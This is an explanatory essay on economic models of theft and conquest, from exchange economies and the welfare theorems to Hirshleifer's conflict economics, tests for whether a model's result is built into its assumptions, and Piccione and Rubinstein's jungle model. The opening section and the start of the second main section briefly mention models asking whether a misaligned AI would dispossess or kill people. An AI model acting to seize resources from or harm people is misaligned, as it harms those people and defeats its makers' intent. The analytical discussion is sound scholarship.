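# Predation and conquest in economic models, and whether the results are built in

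## How do standard economic models treat theft and force?

Economic models of predation and conquest describe people, groups or states that can take goods by force as well as produce and trade them. They form a small branch of economics, mostly written since the 1970s. They use the method of market theory, in which each agent does the best it can for itself and the analyst works out the outcome for everyone. Economists have used such models to study crime, civil war, arms races and taxation by kings. Writers on artificial intelligence have also used them to ask whether a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intend, would trade with people or dispossess them. A standing objection to this work is that the modeller settles the answer when choosing the assumptions. The objection applies equally to the market models without theft that theorists of predation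 start from and alter.

### The exchange economy

The simplest market model is the exchange economy, in which agents start with goods they own securely and trade them voluntarily, and nobody produces anything. In *General Equilibrium*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Levin (2006) gives each agent an endowment, the quantities of goods it starts with, and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to bundles of goods the agent likes better. All agents face the same prices and take them as given. If *e* is an agent's endowment and *p* the list of prices, selling everything would bring in *p · e*, so the agent may choose any bundle *x* that satisfies the budget constraint *p · x ≤ p · e*.

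A competitive equilibrium, also called a Walrasian equilibrium, consists of prices and a bundle of goods for each agent. Each bundle must be the best that the agent's budget allows, and total demand for each good must equal the amount in existence. Suppose Ann starts with 8 loaves and 2 fish, Bob starts with 2 loaves and 8 fish, and each person's utility is their number of loaves times their number of fish. If both goods have a price of 1, each person has a wealth of 10 and does best with 5 loaves and 5 fish. Ann trades 3 loaves for 3 of Bob's fish, total demand for each good equals the 10 units in existence, and each person's utility rises from 16 to 25.

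This model owes its standing to two results, the welfare theorems. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that agents always prefer more to less. The proof is by contradiction. If another division of the same goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off, her new bundle would cost more than her wealth at the equilibrium prices, because otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle would cost at least as much as their wealth. Together, the new bundles would cost more than all the goods in existence, so there would not be enough goods to supply them.

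The second welfare theorem is the converse of the first and needs stronger conditions, among them that everyone starts with at least a little of every good. Under those conditions, any efficient division of goods has prices at which the owners would choose to keep exactly what they have. A society could therefore reach any efficient outcome by redistributing endowments and then letting people trade. Levin warns that the redistribution might have to be large. The model does not include anyone who carries it out or any way for people to resist it.

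Efficiency is a weak standard because, as Levin points out, it can be efficient for one person to own everything. This matters in the jungle model, where the strong take from the weak without using up any resources.

### Where theft drops out

Bob would rather have all 10 loaves and all 10 fish, which would give him a utility of 100, but that bundle costs 20 and he has only 10. The only actions available to him are purchases, so he never considers whether robbing Ann would be worth the penalty. Ann's wealth depends on prices and her endowment, not on anything Bob does. The market-clearing condition also leaves no bread to feed a guard, because everything that exists goes to the traders for their own use.

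The definition of an exchange economy thus includes the assumption that property is secure without anyone spending resources to protect it, and the first welfare theorem depends on this assumption. The proof uses the claim that if Ann prefers another bundle to the one she chose, that bundle must cost more than she has. This follows only if price is the only thing that stops her from getting it.

Teachers of the model acknowledge many of its weaknesses. Levin lists three "heroic implicit assumptions": that everyone faces the same prices, that nobody's purchases move those prices, and that every good has a market anyone may join. His list, which he presents as partial, does not include secure ownership. *GE Analysis* (2025), a set of course slides from Rome, does state this assumption, describing private ownership as the "institutional setting". MIT OpenCourseWare slides from autumn 2025 derive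 the efficiency of the equilibrium solely from the fact that both traders face the same prices. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) observe that economists rarely state, or even notice, their assumption that enforcement is perfect and costless. They call this assumption "Nirvana", a name they borrow from the economist Harold Demsetz.

### Agents who watch each other

Models with theft in them use game theory because a thief and a guard each have to consider what the other will do, while a buyer in a competitive market needs to know only the prices. Three ideas from game theory recur in these models, and one example illustrates all three. Each season, two farmers choose between farming all day and spending part of the day robbing the other's barn. If both farm, each ends up with 10. If one robs while the other farms, the robber ends up with 12 and the victim with 5.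 If both rob, each ends up with 6.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The single-season game has only one, in which both farmers rob, because robbing yields 12 rather than 10 if the neighbour farms, and 6 rather than 5 if the neighbour robs. Both farmers would prefer that neither robbed. Unlike competitive equilibria, Nash equilibria are not generally guaranteed to be efficient.

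Backward induction means solving a multi-stage game by working backward from the last stage. If the farmers know that they will be neighbours for exactly twenty seasons, both will rob in the twentieth because no retaliation can follow. Holding back in the nineteenth season therefore gains them nothing, so both rob then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

The discount factor, usually written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values next period's payoff relative to this period's. To a farmer with a δ of 0.9, a harvest of 10 next season is worth 9 now. The discount factor matters most when the game has no known end. Suppose each farmer leaves the other alone until the first robbery and robs every season afterwards. The first robber then gains 2 at once but loses 4 in every later season, a total loss of 4δ/(1−δ) in today's terms. Peace holds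 if that loss is at least 2, which requires a δ of at least one third. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) reviews models in which patience (a high δ) instead leads to war, because a victory improves the winner's position for years to come.

### How force left the subject

The exclusion of force began as a deliberate assumption. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth took self-interest as the first principle of economics and distinguished between acting with the consent of the others affected, which he called contract, and acting without it, which he called war. Critics of modern economics often quote this passage, and Skaperdas and Vaidya open their paper with it, but Edgeworth's "war" is a broad category. His examples are a general, a fencer and a dealer who cuts his price without asking his rival. He excludes force more plainly a few pages later,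 when he sets up the exchange of two goods between two people and writes that the quantities may change only by consent, adding in brackets "not e.g. by violence". The theory of exchange that follows depends on this condition, and the standard textbook diagram of two people trading two goods is still called the Edgeworth box.

Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists named their standard of efficiency, wrote in his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) that people put their efforts either into producing and transforming goods or into appropriating goods that others have produced. Appropriation in this sense, also called predation, covers theft, force and the threat of force. The distinction still appears in some teaching material. *Pareto's Dichotomy of Human Effort*, on the study site 1cademy, links it to the free CORE Econ textbook, which has a chapter on property and power.

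By then mainstream economics had narrowed. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Jack Hirshleifer contrasts Adam Smith, whose *Wealth of Nations* refers to war dozens of times, with Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* was used to teach generations of students. Marshall defined economics as the study of mankind "in the ordinary business of life", and Hirshleifer found no entry for crime, war or politics in the book's index. Karl Marx put struggle at the centre, but he worked outside the tradition that became standard.

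The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, famous for his work on statistical method, made an early attempt to bring appropriation back. Garfinkel and Skaperdas believe that his 1954 book, *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution*, was the first to model the choice between producing and appropriating, and that it did so for a whole economy. Haavelmo wanted to explain why some regions are rich and others starve without assuming that their people behave differently. According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he anticipated later work on strategic behaviour between countries and on rent-seeking, the pursuit of gains through political favour and similar means that add nothing to output. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that this part of his work had no discernible impact, and Hirshleifer's survey of pioneers does not include him. Moene (2012) returned to the book in *Dissimilarities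 in Economic Evolution* and added "grabbing" to a model of development, so that small initial differences between countries could grow into large gaps.

In his 1993 presidential address to the Western Economic Association, Hirshleifer complained that economists had explained the bright side of self-interest well but had almost entirely overlooked its dark side, by which he meant crime, war and politics. He argued that economics applies to the dark side too, because robbers, like bakers, face scarcity and choose among alternatives, and their choices also add up to an equilibrium. He thought economics still needed a theory of the technology of struggle to go with its theory of production. Economists now usually fill this gap with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning.

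Hirshleifer knew that economists had studied theft. Gary Becker published a theory of crime in 1968 in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the likely punishment, and a government chooses how much to spend on catching and punishing offenders. In 1967 Gordon Tullock had asked what society loses through theft, given that the stolen goods still exist and have just changed hands. He answered that it loses the effort on both sides, which includes the burglar's time and tools and the householder's locks. Tullock extended the argument to firms that spend money to win a monopoly or a tariff, and the literature on rent-seeking grew from that work. Hirshleifer also credits a 1974 book by Tullock as perhaps the first to analyse conflict with the ordinary economic tools of preferences and opportunities.

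Hirshleifer objected that none of this had been "woven into the central fabric of economic thought". Crime, lawsuits, strikes and rent-seeking each had their specialists but no common theory, whereas the economics of trade, labour and public finance all rest on the theory of production and exchange. The way the models were built made this separation easy. Becker's offender steals within an economy whose wages and prices the theory takes as given. Rent-seekers usually compete for a prize of fixed size. *Production Conflict Models* contrasts this with models in which the contestants produce the prize themselves, so that every hour spent fighting makes it smaller. A student could learn about burglary in one course and the welfare theorems in another without having to reconcile them. Skaperdas and Vaidya, writing thirty-three years after Hirshleifer's address, make much the same complaint, though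 they see interest reviving as sanctions and rivalry between states bring security back into the study of trade.

### Is the omission harmless?

Leaving force out of a model is defensible where it makes little difference, since all models omit most of the world. A shopper in Oslo does not consider robbing the baker, and the baker does not set the price of bread with robbery in mind. Where police and courts work, the assumption that ownership is secure is close to true, and the cost of protecting it can be ignored, much as air resistance can be when calculating how a stone falls.

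Skaperdas and Vaidya test the defence against losses that economists already take seriously. Taxes and tariffs discourage some trades that would have benefited both sides, and the value of those missing trades, called the deadweight loss, takes up a good part of an economics degree. These are some of the estimates they collect:

| What the estimate covers | Size |
|---|---|
| Deadweight loss from US income tax | 0.5 to 2.48 per cent of output a year |
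| Deadweight loss from trade restrictions | 0.01 to 0.2 per cent of GDP a year |
| World military spending, 2023 | about 2.3 per cent of world GDP |
| Cost to the United States of the Iraq and Afghanistan wars | $4 to 6 trillion, equivalent to 1.25 to 2 per cent of GDP a year |
| Conflict of all kinds, average over many countries and thirty years | 8 per cent of consumption |
| The same, in many low-income countries | about half of consumption |
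| Growth of mafia activity in two regions of southern Italy | 16 per cent of GDP per head |
| Terrorism in the Basque Country, 1980s and 1990s | about 10 per cent of GDP per head |

They conclude that the costs of conflict far exceed deadweight losses "by any measure". That is too strong for individual items, since the highest estimate of the loss from income tax is slightly above the world's military spending. But that estimate dates from 1999, and later work has settled on much smaller distortions. Military spending alone is more than ten times the largest estimate of the loss from tariffs and other trade restrictions.

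A better objection is that deadweight losses and military budgets measure different things. A deadweight loss leaves out the tax revenue, which somebody else gets to spend, while a military budget is gross spending. But gross spending is the right measure for this question, because if nobody could attack, nobody would need an army, and the soldiers and engineers could make something else. Military research has produced useful things, such as the internet, but Skaperdas and Vaidya reply that the same money spent directly on civilian research should do at least as well.

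Their figures for non-violent conflict deserve less weight. One estimate puts rent-seeking at about a quarter of American output in 1985, and another puts "persuasion" of all kinds at up to 30 per cent in 2012. Some of this spending is useful, since lawsuits help to establish facts and advertising tells people what is for sale. The authors accept that nobody knows how much of it is waste.

So the defence holds for the baker in Oslo, but it is a poor general rule. More than seventy countries have had a civil war since 1945, and estimates of the cost of such a war range from about 9 per cent of GDP to 17.5 per cent of income per head every year. People pay for security even in peaceful places. California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 per cent of what it spent on higher education.

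However, leaving out an expense of 3 per cent of GDP might change none of a model's conclusions, while leaving out a smaller one might reverse them. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in their 1956 theorem of the second best that when one condition for efficiency fails, meeting the others may make things worse. Skaperdas and Vaidya give an example using the textbook model of free trade, in which a small country never loses by opening its borders. They add two groups inside the country that arm themselves to fight over part of its oil-producing land. If the world price of oil is somewhat higher than the home price, opening the border makes the land more valuable, so both groups arm more heavily, and the extra arms cost more than the country gains from trade. The country gains overall only if the world price is much higher than the home price, or if it is lower, because the country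 then imports oil and the land is less worth fighting over.

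## When is a model's result built into its assumptions?

An economist who favours free trade could object that trade does harm in the oil example only because the model includes two armed groups and a disputed oil field. Skaperdas and Vaidya could reply that the textbook model always shows a gain from trade because it leaves armed groups out. Both would be right in one sense, since every result in either model follows from its assumptions. Critics often say that results are built into models of conquest, from the jungle model to a recent theorem about an AI that kills all other consumers. This accusation is useful only if "built in" means more than "follows from the assumptions", which is true of the conclusion of every valid argument.

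### What the complaint can mean

If the premises of a valid deduction are true, its conclusion cannot be false, so in a logical sense the conclusion adds nothing to them. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, because it is then hard to explain how anyone learns anything from a proof. The usual answer is that people do not see all the consequences of what they assume. Gibbard and Varian (1978) argue similarly in *Economic Models* that theorems bring out features of a model that may not be apparent from its postulates.

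A model's result can follow from its rules even though few people would guess it from reading them, as in Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling scatters dimes and pennies over a board of 64 squares, leaving some squares empty. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and the moves continue until every coin meets it. The coins usually end up in sharply separated blocks, although the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbours to match it. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, confirmed this on a computer.

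A model is not flawed just because its result follows from its assumptions. Critics who call a result built in may mean that the conclusion only restates one of the assumptions. Or they may mean that the modeller wanted the conclusion and chose assumptions that would produce it.

Theorists routinely work backwards from a fact they want to explain, as Schelling did, and this does not make their models faulty. But if a competent theorist could build a model for almost any conclusion, and another for its opposite, the existence of a model for a conclusion is no reason to believe it. The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer calls choosing assumptions for the results they produce "theoretical cherry picking". Statistical work has a similar weakness. Economists often estimate the unknown numbers in a model by choosing some features of the data and adjusting the numbers until the model reproduces those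 features. According to *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026), researchers who choose the features after seeing the data can often get any estimate they want.

Sugden suggests a way to spot a rigged model without knowing its author's motives. If a model's agents are brilliant calculators in one part and follow crude rules of thumb in another, for no apparent reason, he suspects the modeller has "cobbled together" assumptions to reach a predetermined result.

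A result is built into a model if it only restates one of the model's assumptions and would disappear if that assumption were replaced with an equally plausible one. Both conditions are necessary. "People with larger budgets can afford more" restates what a budget is, but no plausible replacement would remove it, so it is obvious rather than built in. A result that takes forty pages to derive and fails when one number changes is fragile, but it isn't built in because it doesn't restate an assumption.

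### Do false assumptions matter?

Modellers accused of choosing convenient assumptions often answer that all assumptions are unrealistic. They usually rely on Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what they want to explain, and that also testing the realism of its assumptions was "fundamentally wrong". A physicist who assumes a vacuum can accurately predict how a compact ball falls from a roof, but not how a feather does. The assumption is false in both cases, and only testing the predictions shows where that matters.

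Gibbard and Varian agree that no independent standard exists for when an assumption is realistic enough. But they object that economists use models to work out what would happen in new conditions, and that past accuracy is a guide to new conditions only if the model was accurate because its assumptions were close to the truth. For example, one model of the baker in Oslo might leave robbery out of a customer's possible actions, while another includes it but assumes the police make it unprofitable. Both correctly predict that customers pay for their bread, so by Friedman's standard they are equally good while the police are working. If the police go on strike, only the second model can predict robbery.

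Gibbard and Varian also defend models they call caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate one feature of the world to isolate its effects. For example, Michael Spence built a model of the job market in which education does nothing for a worker's productivity. He did not believe this, but assumed it to isolate another reason why employers might pay graduates more, which is that a degree shows what sort of person the applicant is. A caricature can help to explain the world if its conclusion is robust, meaning that it still holds when the theorist exaggerates in a different way.

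Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions are dubious but people forget it was a caricature and apply its conclusions to the real economy without enough criticism. He imagines a theorist, Q, who derives a result, X, from certain assumptions, in a passage that Foss (2014) quotes at length in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*. Others then write that "Q shows that X", without mentioning the assumptions. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, X's defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X stands until the data refute it. Pfleiderer wants economists to filter out models with dubious assumptions before they take the conclusions seriously.

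*Chameleon models in economics*, a reply to Pfleiderer, recommends testing such models against data wherever possible instead of rejecting them in advance. This is good advice in macroeconomics, where governments publish new figures every quarter. It helps much less with models of a conquest that has not happened, which we have to judge mostly by their assumptions.

### Finding the assumption that does the work

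George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market shows how to scrutinize a model's assumptions. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50 per cent more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. Suppose that the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000. At a price of $1,000, owners offer only the cars worth less than $1,000 to them. The average car on sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

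Now suppose that owners know as little as buyers. The average car is worth $1,000 to an owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so they can trade at any price in between. Sugden points out that Akerlof changed only the assumption about information, which is a good reason to think that uneven information stops trade in the model.

Akerlof's result also depends on the 50 per cent, which Sugden treats as a harmless detail. If cars were worth more than twice as much to buyers as to owners, the average car on sale at $1,000 would be worth more than $1,000 to a buyer, and cars would still sell despite the uneven information. The result therefore requires both a gap in knowledge and a limit on the gains from trade.

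In *Economics Rules* (2015), Dani Rodrik calls an assumption critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. A Cato Institute review of the book illustrates this with the minimum wage, which reduces employment in a model where employers take the going wage as given but can increase employment in a model where employers can influence wages. Rodrik advises finding out which critical assumption fits the labour market in question, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask which model is correct everywhere.

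Critical assumptions are harder to find in larger models. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, sort assumptions by purpose. Substantial assumptions describe the cause the modeller wants to study. Galilean assumptions remove other causes that would interfere, as Galileo tried to remove friction. Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable, and the modeller hopes they don't affect the result. A result that depends on a tractability assumption is suspect, because it may be a by-product of the mathematics.

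Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman's substantial assumptions include economies of scale, transport costs and workers who can move. To avoid modelling a transport industry, he also assumed that part of every shipment melts away on the journey, like an iceberg. In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced the melting shipments with ordinary transport charges and changed the formula for consumers' preferences. Industry still gathered in one region when transport was cheap and economies of scale were large. In Krugman's model a tiny change in conditions can also tip all industry into one region, but Diego Puga found that the move becomes gradual if firms differ or the growing region becomes congested.

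Cartwright (2009), in *The vanity of rigour in economics*, thinks it is unfair to attack economists merely for making unrealistic assumptions. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, she complains instead that economists rarely vary their tractability assumptions, which most need varying. A rigorous proof shows only that the conclusion follows from all the assumptions together, including those made for convenience, so it does not remove this worry. There can be many such assumptions. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Map Is Not the Territory* cites Cartwright in support of the point that models in the style of the macroeconomist Robert Lucas need an extremely long list of unrealistic assumptions. By contrast, the MIT economist Jonathan Gruber, quoted in Cartwright (2025), *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?*, boasts that economists explain a great deal "with very few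 pretty basic assumptions".

Philosophers disagree about how much it proves when a result survives changes to a model's assumptions. Sugden argues that comparing models with one another cannot by itself show that a result holds in the real world. Schelling showed that coins separate on a chequerboard, and they would probably separate on a board of hexagons too, but it takes an inductive inference to conclude that the same process separates people in a real city such as Baltimore. Sugden thinks this inference is justified to the extent that the model describes a world that could be real, much as a good novel describes people who could exist.

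Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that robustness can still change what it is reasonable to believe. Someone who trusts the substantial assumptions more than the tractability assumptions should become more confident in the result on learning that it does not depend on the tractability assumptions. This works only if the models being compared differ in the assumptions that might be producing the result. In *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012) they answer two critics, Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova, who object that models are rarely independent enough. The objection is a serious one for models of predation. If ten models of war all assume that the winner takes everything, their agreement about what the winner gets is not evidence.

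### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to put to any model of conquest or of peaceful trade.

1. Does the result need more than one step from a single assumption? (the steps test)
2. Does the result survive when an equally plausible assumption replaces the one that does most of the work? (the replacement test)
3. Can one work out from the model when the result fails? (the failure test)
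4. Does the model yield a prediction that somebody could check and that the modeller did not put in? (the prediction test)

A built-in result fails both the steps test and the replacement test. The other two tests measure how much a model adds to what its author already believed. The prediction test keeps what is sound in Friedman's position, and it resembles a common practice. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* notes that many economists who fit a model to data also compare it with features of the data that they did not use in fitting it.

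All four tests require judgement. For the steps test, it is better to count ideas than lines of algebra, because a long proof may contain only a short idea. The replacement test depends on what counts as equally plausible, which people can disagree about even if they accept every line of the proof. The failure test does not show that every result that holds throughout a model is built in. The first welfare theorem, for example, has no exceptions within the exchange economy, but proving it takes a real argument. A result can also pass all four tests and still be false.

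### Should Bob rob Ann?

Suppose Ann has 10 loaves, Bob prefers more loaves to fewer, and he can take hers without losing anything himself and with no risk of failure. He can stay at home and gain nothing or rob her and gain 10 loaves, so he robs her.

This result is built in. If Bob wants more, and taking is free and certain to succeed, it follows in one step that he robs. It is at least as plausible that robbery takes effort and sometimes fails, and then the conclusion no longer follows. The model has no circumstances in which Bob stays at home, so it predicts only that he takes whatever he can reach.

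Now let a robbery cost Bob 2 loaves' worth of effort. It succeeds with probability *q*, and if it fails he gets nothing from Ann and pays a penalty of 5 loaves. Averaged over many attempts, his gain from each is

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) − 2.

This is positive only if *q* is greater than 7/15, or about 47 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of success Bob gains 6.5 loaves on average and robs Ann. With a 30 per cent chance he loses 2.5 and stays at home. In general, if the loot is *V*, the effort *c* and the penalty *L*, robbery pays when

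*q* > (*c* + *L*)/(*V* + *L*).

If Bob would also lose a trade with Ann worth 3 loaves to him, the chance of success he needs rises from 7/15 to 10/15.

The first model is the special case in which *c* is 0 and *q* is 1. If the effort instead costs 12 loaves, Bob never gains from robbery, because even certain success would bring in only 10. Assuming such a cost builds peace into the model, just as the first model's assumptions built in robbery. The formula shows what Bob's choice depends on but not the actual numbers, which in a fuller model would depend partly on what Ann does, such as buying a lock.

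The second model also makes a prediction that nobody built into it. If Bob has a 90 per cent chance of success, his average gain is 6.5 loaves. Doubling the penalty reduces the gain to 6. Doubling the chance of failure, from 10 to 20 per cent, reduces it to 5, because a robber who fails loses the loot and also pays the penalty. So more frequent arrests should deter Bob more than harsher sentences, and researchers could check this prediction against crime figures. But it depends on a tractability assumption, that Bob cares only about his average gain. If the doubled penalty would ruin him, he might fear it more than the extra arrests.

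### What a built-in result is good for

A model with a built-in result can still improve an argument. Since the deduction is valid, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and it helps to know which. Someone who expects Bob to stay at home in the first model might deny that he wants more bread at Ann's expense, which is a claim about his character. Someone else might deny that robbery takes no effort and carries no risk, which is a claim about locks and police. Both expect Bob to stay at home, but different evidence would change their minds.

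In Farrell's *Here's why economists should be more humble*, the interviewer asked Rodrik about the complaint that economists can build a model to show almost anything. Rodrik answered that models keep arguments coherent and "lay bare the critical assumptions" behind their conclusions. Aydinonat's *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices* similarly proposes treating models as arguments and tools for arguing.

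A very simple model can also refute a general claim. The first model of Bob, however unrealistic, is a counterexample to the claim that self-interested people will always choose trade over robbery. Schelling thought his coins could at least discredit statements beginning "It stands to reason that", by showing that such a statement might be true and still not stand to reason. Ariel Rubinstein used a model of costless seizure in a related way, to expose the rhetoric of market theory.

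## What happens if the strong can take without cost?

In the first model of Bob and Ann, robbery cost nothing and always succeeded. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, apply the same assumption to a whole economy. Their model, the jungle, has the goods and preferences of an exchange economy, but it has a ranking of people by strength instead of endowments. Everyone knows the ranking, and anyone can take anything from a weaker person, who gives it up without a fight. Each person can consume only a limited amount.

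The model does not explain where strength comes from. It also assumes that using force consumes no resources and that the weak cannot join together against the strong. Piccione and Rubinstein point out similar gaps in the model of an exchange economy, which does not explain where endowments come from, treats trade and law enforcement as free, and has no coalitions either.

Taking without a fight is more common than the word "jungle" suggests. Rowat and Kerber (2014), in *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games*, give the examples of merchant ships that surrender to pirates, junior staff who put up with abusive seniors, and opponents of a new government who still pay their taxes. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, add the losers of elections, who concede publicly so that their supporters will not start a civil war.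 In all these cases the weaker side knows it would lose. The assumption that the strong can take without a fight is much less plausible where both sides think they might win.

### Choosing in order of strength

A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which no person can do better by taking goods that a weaker person holds or that nobody holds. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every jungle has an equilibrium by constructing one. The strongest person takes the bundle they like best from all the goods, up to their capacity. The second strongest does the same with what remains, and so on down the ranking. Nobody then wants to rob anyone weaker, because whatever the weaker person holds was available when the stronger person chose.

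The paper's appendix has an example with two people and three goods. Suppose that the people are Bob, who is stronger, and Ann, and that the goods are 1 unit of honey, 2½ of bread and 2 of fish. Neither person can consume more than 3 units in total. Each gets a utility of

3*h* + 2√(3 + *b*) + 2√(3 + *f*)

from *h* units of honey, *b* of bread and *f* of fish.

A unit of honey adds 3 to Bob's utility, while a unit of bread or fish never adds more than about 0.58, so he takes all the honey, which is 1 unit. He has room for 2 more units. Each extra bit of bread is worth less to him than the one before, and the same is true of fish, so he does best with 1 unit of each. Ann has room for everything that remains, which is 1½ units of bread and 1 of fish. Listed as honey, bread and fish, Bob's bundle is (1, 1, 1), with a utility of 11, and Ann's is (0, 3/2, 1), with a utility of about 8.24.

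Piccione and Rubinstein use the example to ask whether market prices could support this outcome if both people's property became secure. Bob holds equal amounts of bread and fish, so he would keep them only if the two had the same price. But Ann has more bread than fish, and at equal prices she would sell some bread to buy fish, so no prices make both of them content to keep what they have. Prices can come arbitrarily close to supporting the outcome if honey is extremely expensive compared with the other goods, which makes Bob almost infinitely richer than Ann.

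Strength does not always bring wealth in this sense. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) describes four people choosing between two clubs with two places each. The strongest prefers one club and everyone else prefers the other, so the weakest has to join the strongest in the unpopular club. Prices could keep the weakest there only if the popular club cost more, so the strongest would hold one of the cheaper places.

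### The welfare theorems in the jungle

The jungle equilibrium is Pareto efficient if each person has only one best choice, a result that parallels the first welfare theorem. Suppose another division of the goods made somebody better off and nobody worse off. The strongest person whose bundle would change could have chosen the new bundle, because everyone stronger keeps the same bundle as before. That person's one best choice was a different bundle, so the new one must be worse for them, which contradicts the supposition.

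Some efficient divisions are not the jungle equilibrium for any ranking, so the second welfare theorem has no general counterpart in the jungle. In the example, giving Ann and Bob half of everything is efficient because it maximizes the sum of their utilities, and a market would preserve that division if each owned half of everything at the start. But two people can be ranked in only two ways, and under either ranking one of them gets all the honey. With more people there are more rankings, but still a finite number, while divisible goods usually allow infinitely many efficient divisions.

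The theorem does hold for houses, if each person can occupy only one and is never indifferent between two. Richter and Rubinstein prove it by showing that in any efficient assignment at least one person has their favourite house. If nobody did, each person could point to whoever held their favourite, and following the pointing would eventually lead back to someone already visited. Everyone in that loop could then move to their favourite house, so the assignment would not be efficient. Richter and Rubinstein then rank a person who has their favourite house as the strongest, set that person and house aside, and repeat the argument with the rest. The resulting ranking produces the original assignment.

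### The limit on consumption

Ann has bread and fish only because Bob cannot consume more than 3 units. Without that limit he would take all 5½, since more of any good always raises his utility. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that the jungle equilibrium would then be "uninteresting", because the strongest person would get everything, but they do not accept that the limit is artificial.

Piccione and Rubinstein argue that there are physical limits to what anyone can consume, so a model with a limit is at least as realistic as one without. They agree that people may want unlimited wealth, but for influence, display or status, and they think it is a mistake to model these desires in the same way as the need for food. Standard market models, like theirs, leave these desires out.

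This defence works well for goods such as bread and fish but poorly for conquest, since rulers have often wanted land and gold for exactly the reasons that Piccione and Rubinstein set aside. The comparison with market models is also incomplete. An exchange economy works without a limit on consumption because a budget still restrains a consumer with unlimited wants, but in the jungle that limit is the only restraint on the strongest person.

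Piccione and Rubinstein also mention interpreting the limit as one on what a person can protect, and warn that the equilibrium may then be inefficient. Suppose, in the example, that Bob could enjoy more than 3 units but guard only 3. If he gave Ann 0.1 units of fish for 0.103 units of bread, both would be slightly better off. But he would then hold 3.003 units, more than he could guard, so the exchange does not take place.

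Two of the jungle model's results are built in, according to the tests set out earlier. The first is that Bob gets his favourite bundle, which happens for the same reason that he robbed Ann in the first model. The second is that Ann gets anything at all, which happens only because the model limits how much Bob can consume. If he had a use for everything, she would get nothing.

The efficiency result is less trivial. Its proof combines several assumptions, and it holds even without the limit, because leaving everything with Bob is also efficient. It fails if force uses up resources, as force did for Tullock's burglar and householder, so it is fragile rather than built in. The model also does well on the failure test, since economists have worked out many of the conditions under which efficiency fails.

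The jungle model does less well on the prediction test. Richter and Rubinstein point out that rising in the ranking can never hurt a person in the housing jungle. In a housing market, someone who starts with a house they like better can end up worse off if the other traders like that house less. One could check the claim about rank in an organisation that assigns offices by seniority, but few people would be surprised to find it true.

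### The University of the Jungle

At the end of their paper, Piccione describes the model as a theoretical study of coercion, while Rubinstein calls it mainly a "rhetorical exercise". When Rubinstein lectures on it, he asks his audience to imagine the first class of an economics course at the University of the Jungle. The lecturer proves that an equilibrium exists and is efficient, compares the distribution of strength with the distribution of endowments, and adds the usual remarks about externalities and the role of government. Textbooks present competitive equilibrium in this way, and Rubinstein wants to expose the message that students take from it. In *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle*, Rubinstein and Yıldız (2021) argue more bluntly that economists who use the welfare theorems to praise the market could praise the jungle in much the same way.

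In one of the original paper's examples, the market and the jungle look especially alike. A chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while each merchant has some gold and wants only a house. In a market, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of the rest, and so on. If the chief were the weakest person in a jungle and the richer merchants were also the stronger ones, each merchant would get the same house as in the market.

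Rubinstein replies to the argument that markets encourage people to produce by saying that the jungle encourages them to become strong, which helps a society defend itself. He also disputes the argument that markets avoid the waste of conflict. He argues that the weak give in without a fight when everyone knows who is stronger, and that trade has its own costs. He does not recommend the jungle, but thinks our verdict on either system should depend on what people bring to it. We may accept a market's outcome if the initial holdings reflect values we want to promote, but not if people acquired them unfairly or dishonestly. He applies the same standard to strength.

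This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a system must be fair or desirable because its outcome is efficient. But it does not make markets and jungles equivalent. When goods are divisible, someone who can redistribute endowments can steer a market to many more outcomes than a jungle can reach. Rubinstein's reply about production is also weak, because effort spent becoming strong can't go into growing food. The jungle model cannot measure that loss, since it treats strength as fixed and requiring no effort to acquire.

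### When the jungle wastes goods

The definition of a jungle equilibrium covers only robberies with one victim at a time. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this restriction makes no difference if preferences and capacities are smooth, meaning roughly that people can always gain from small changes in the mix of goods they hold. In that case, anyone who could gain by robbing several people could also gain by taking a little of one good from one of them.

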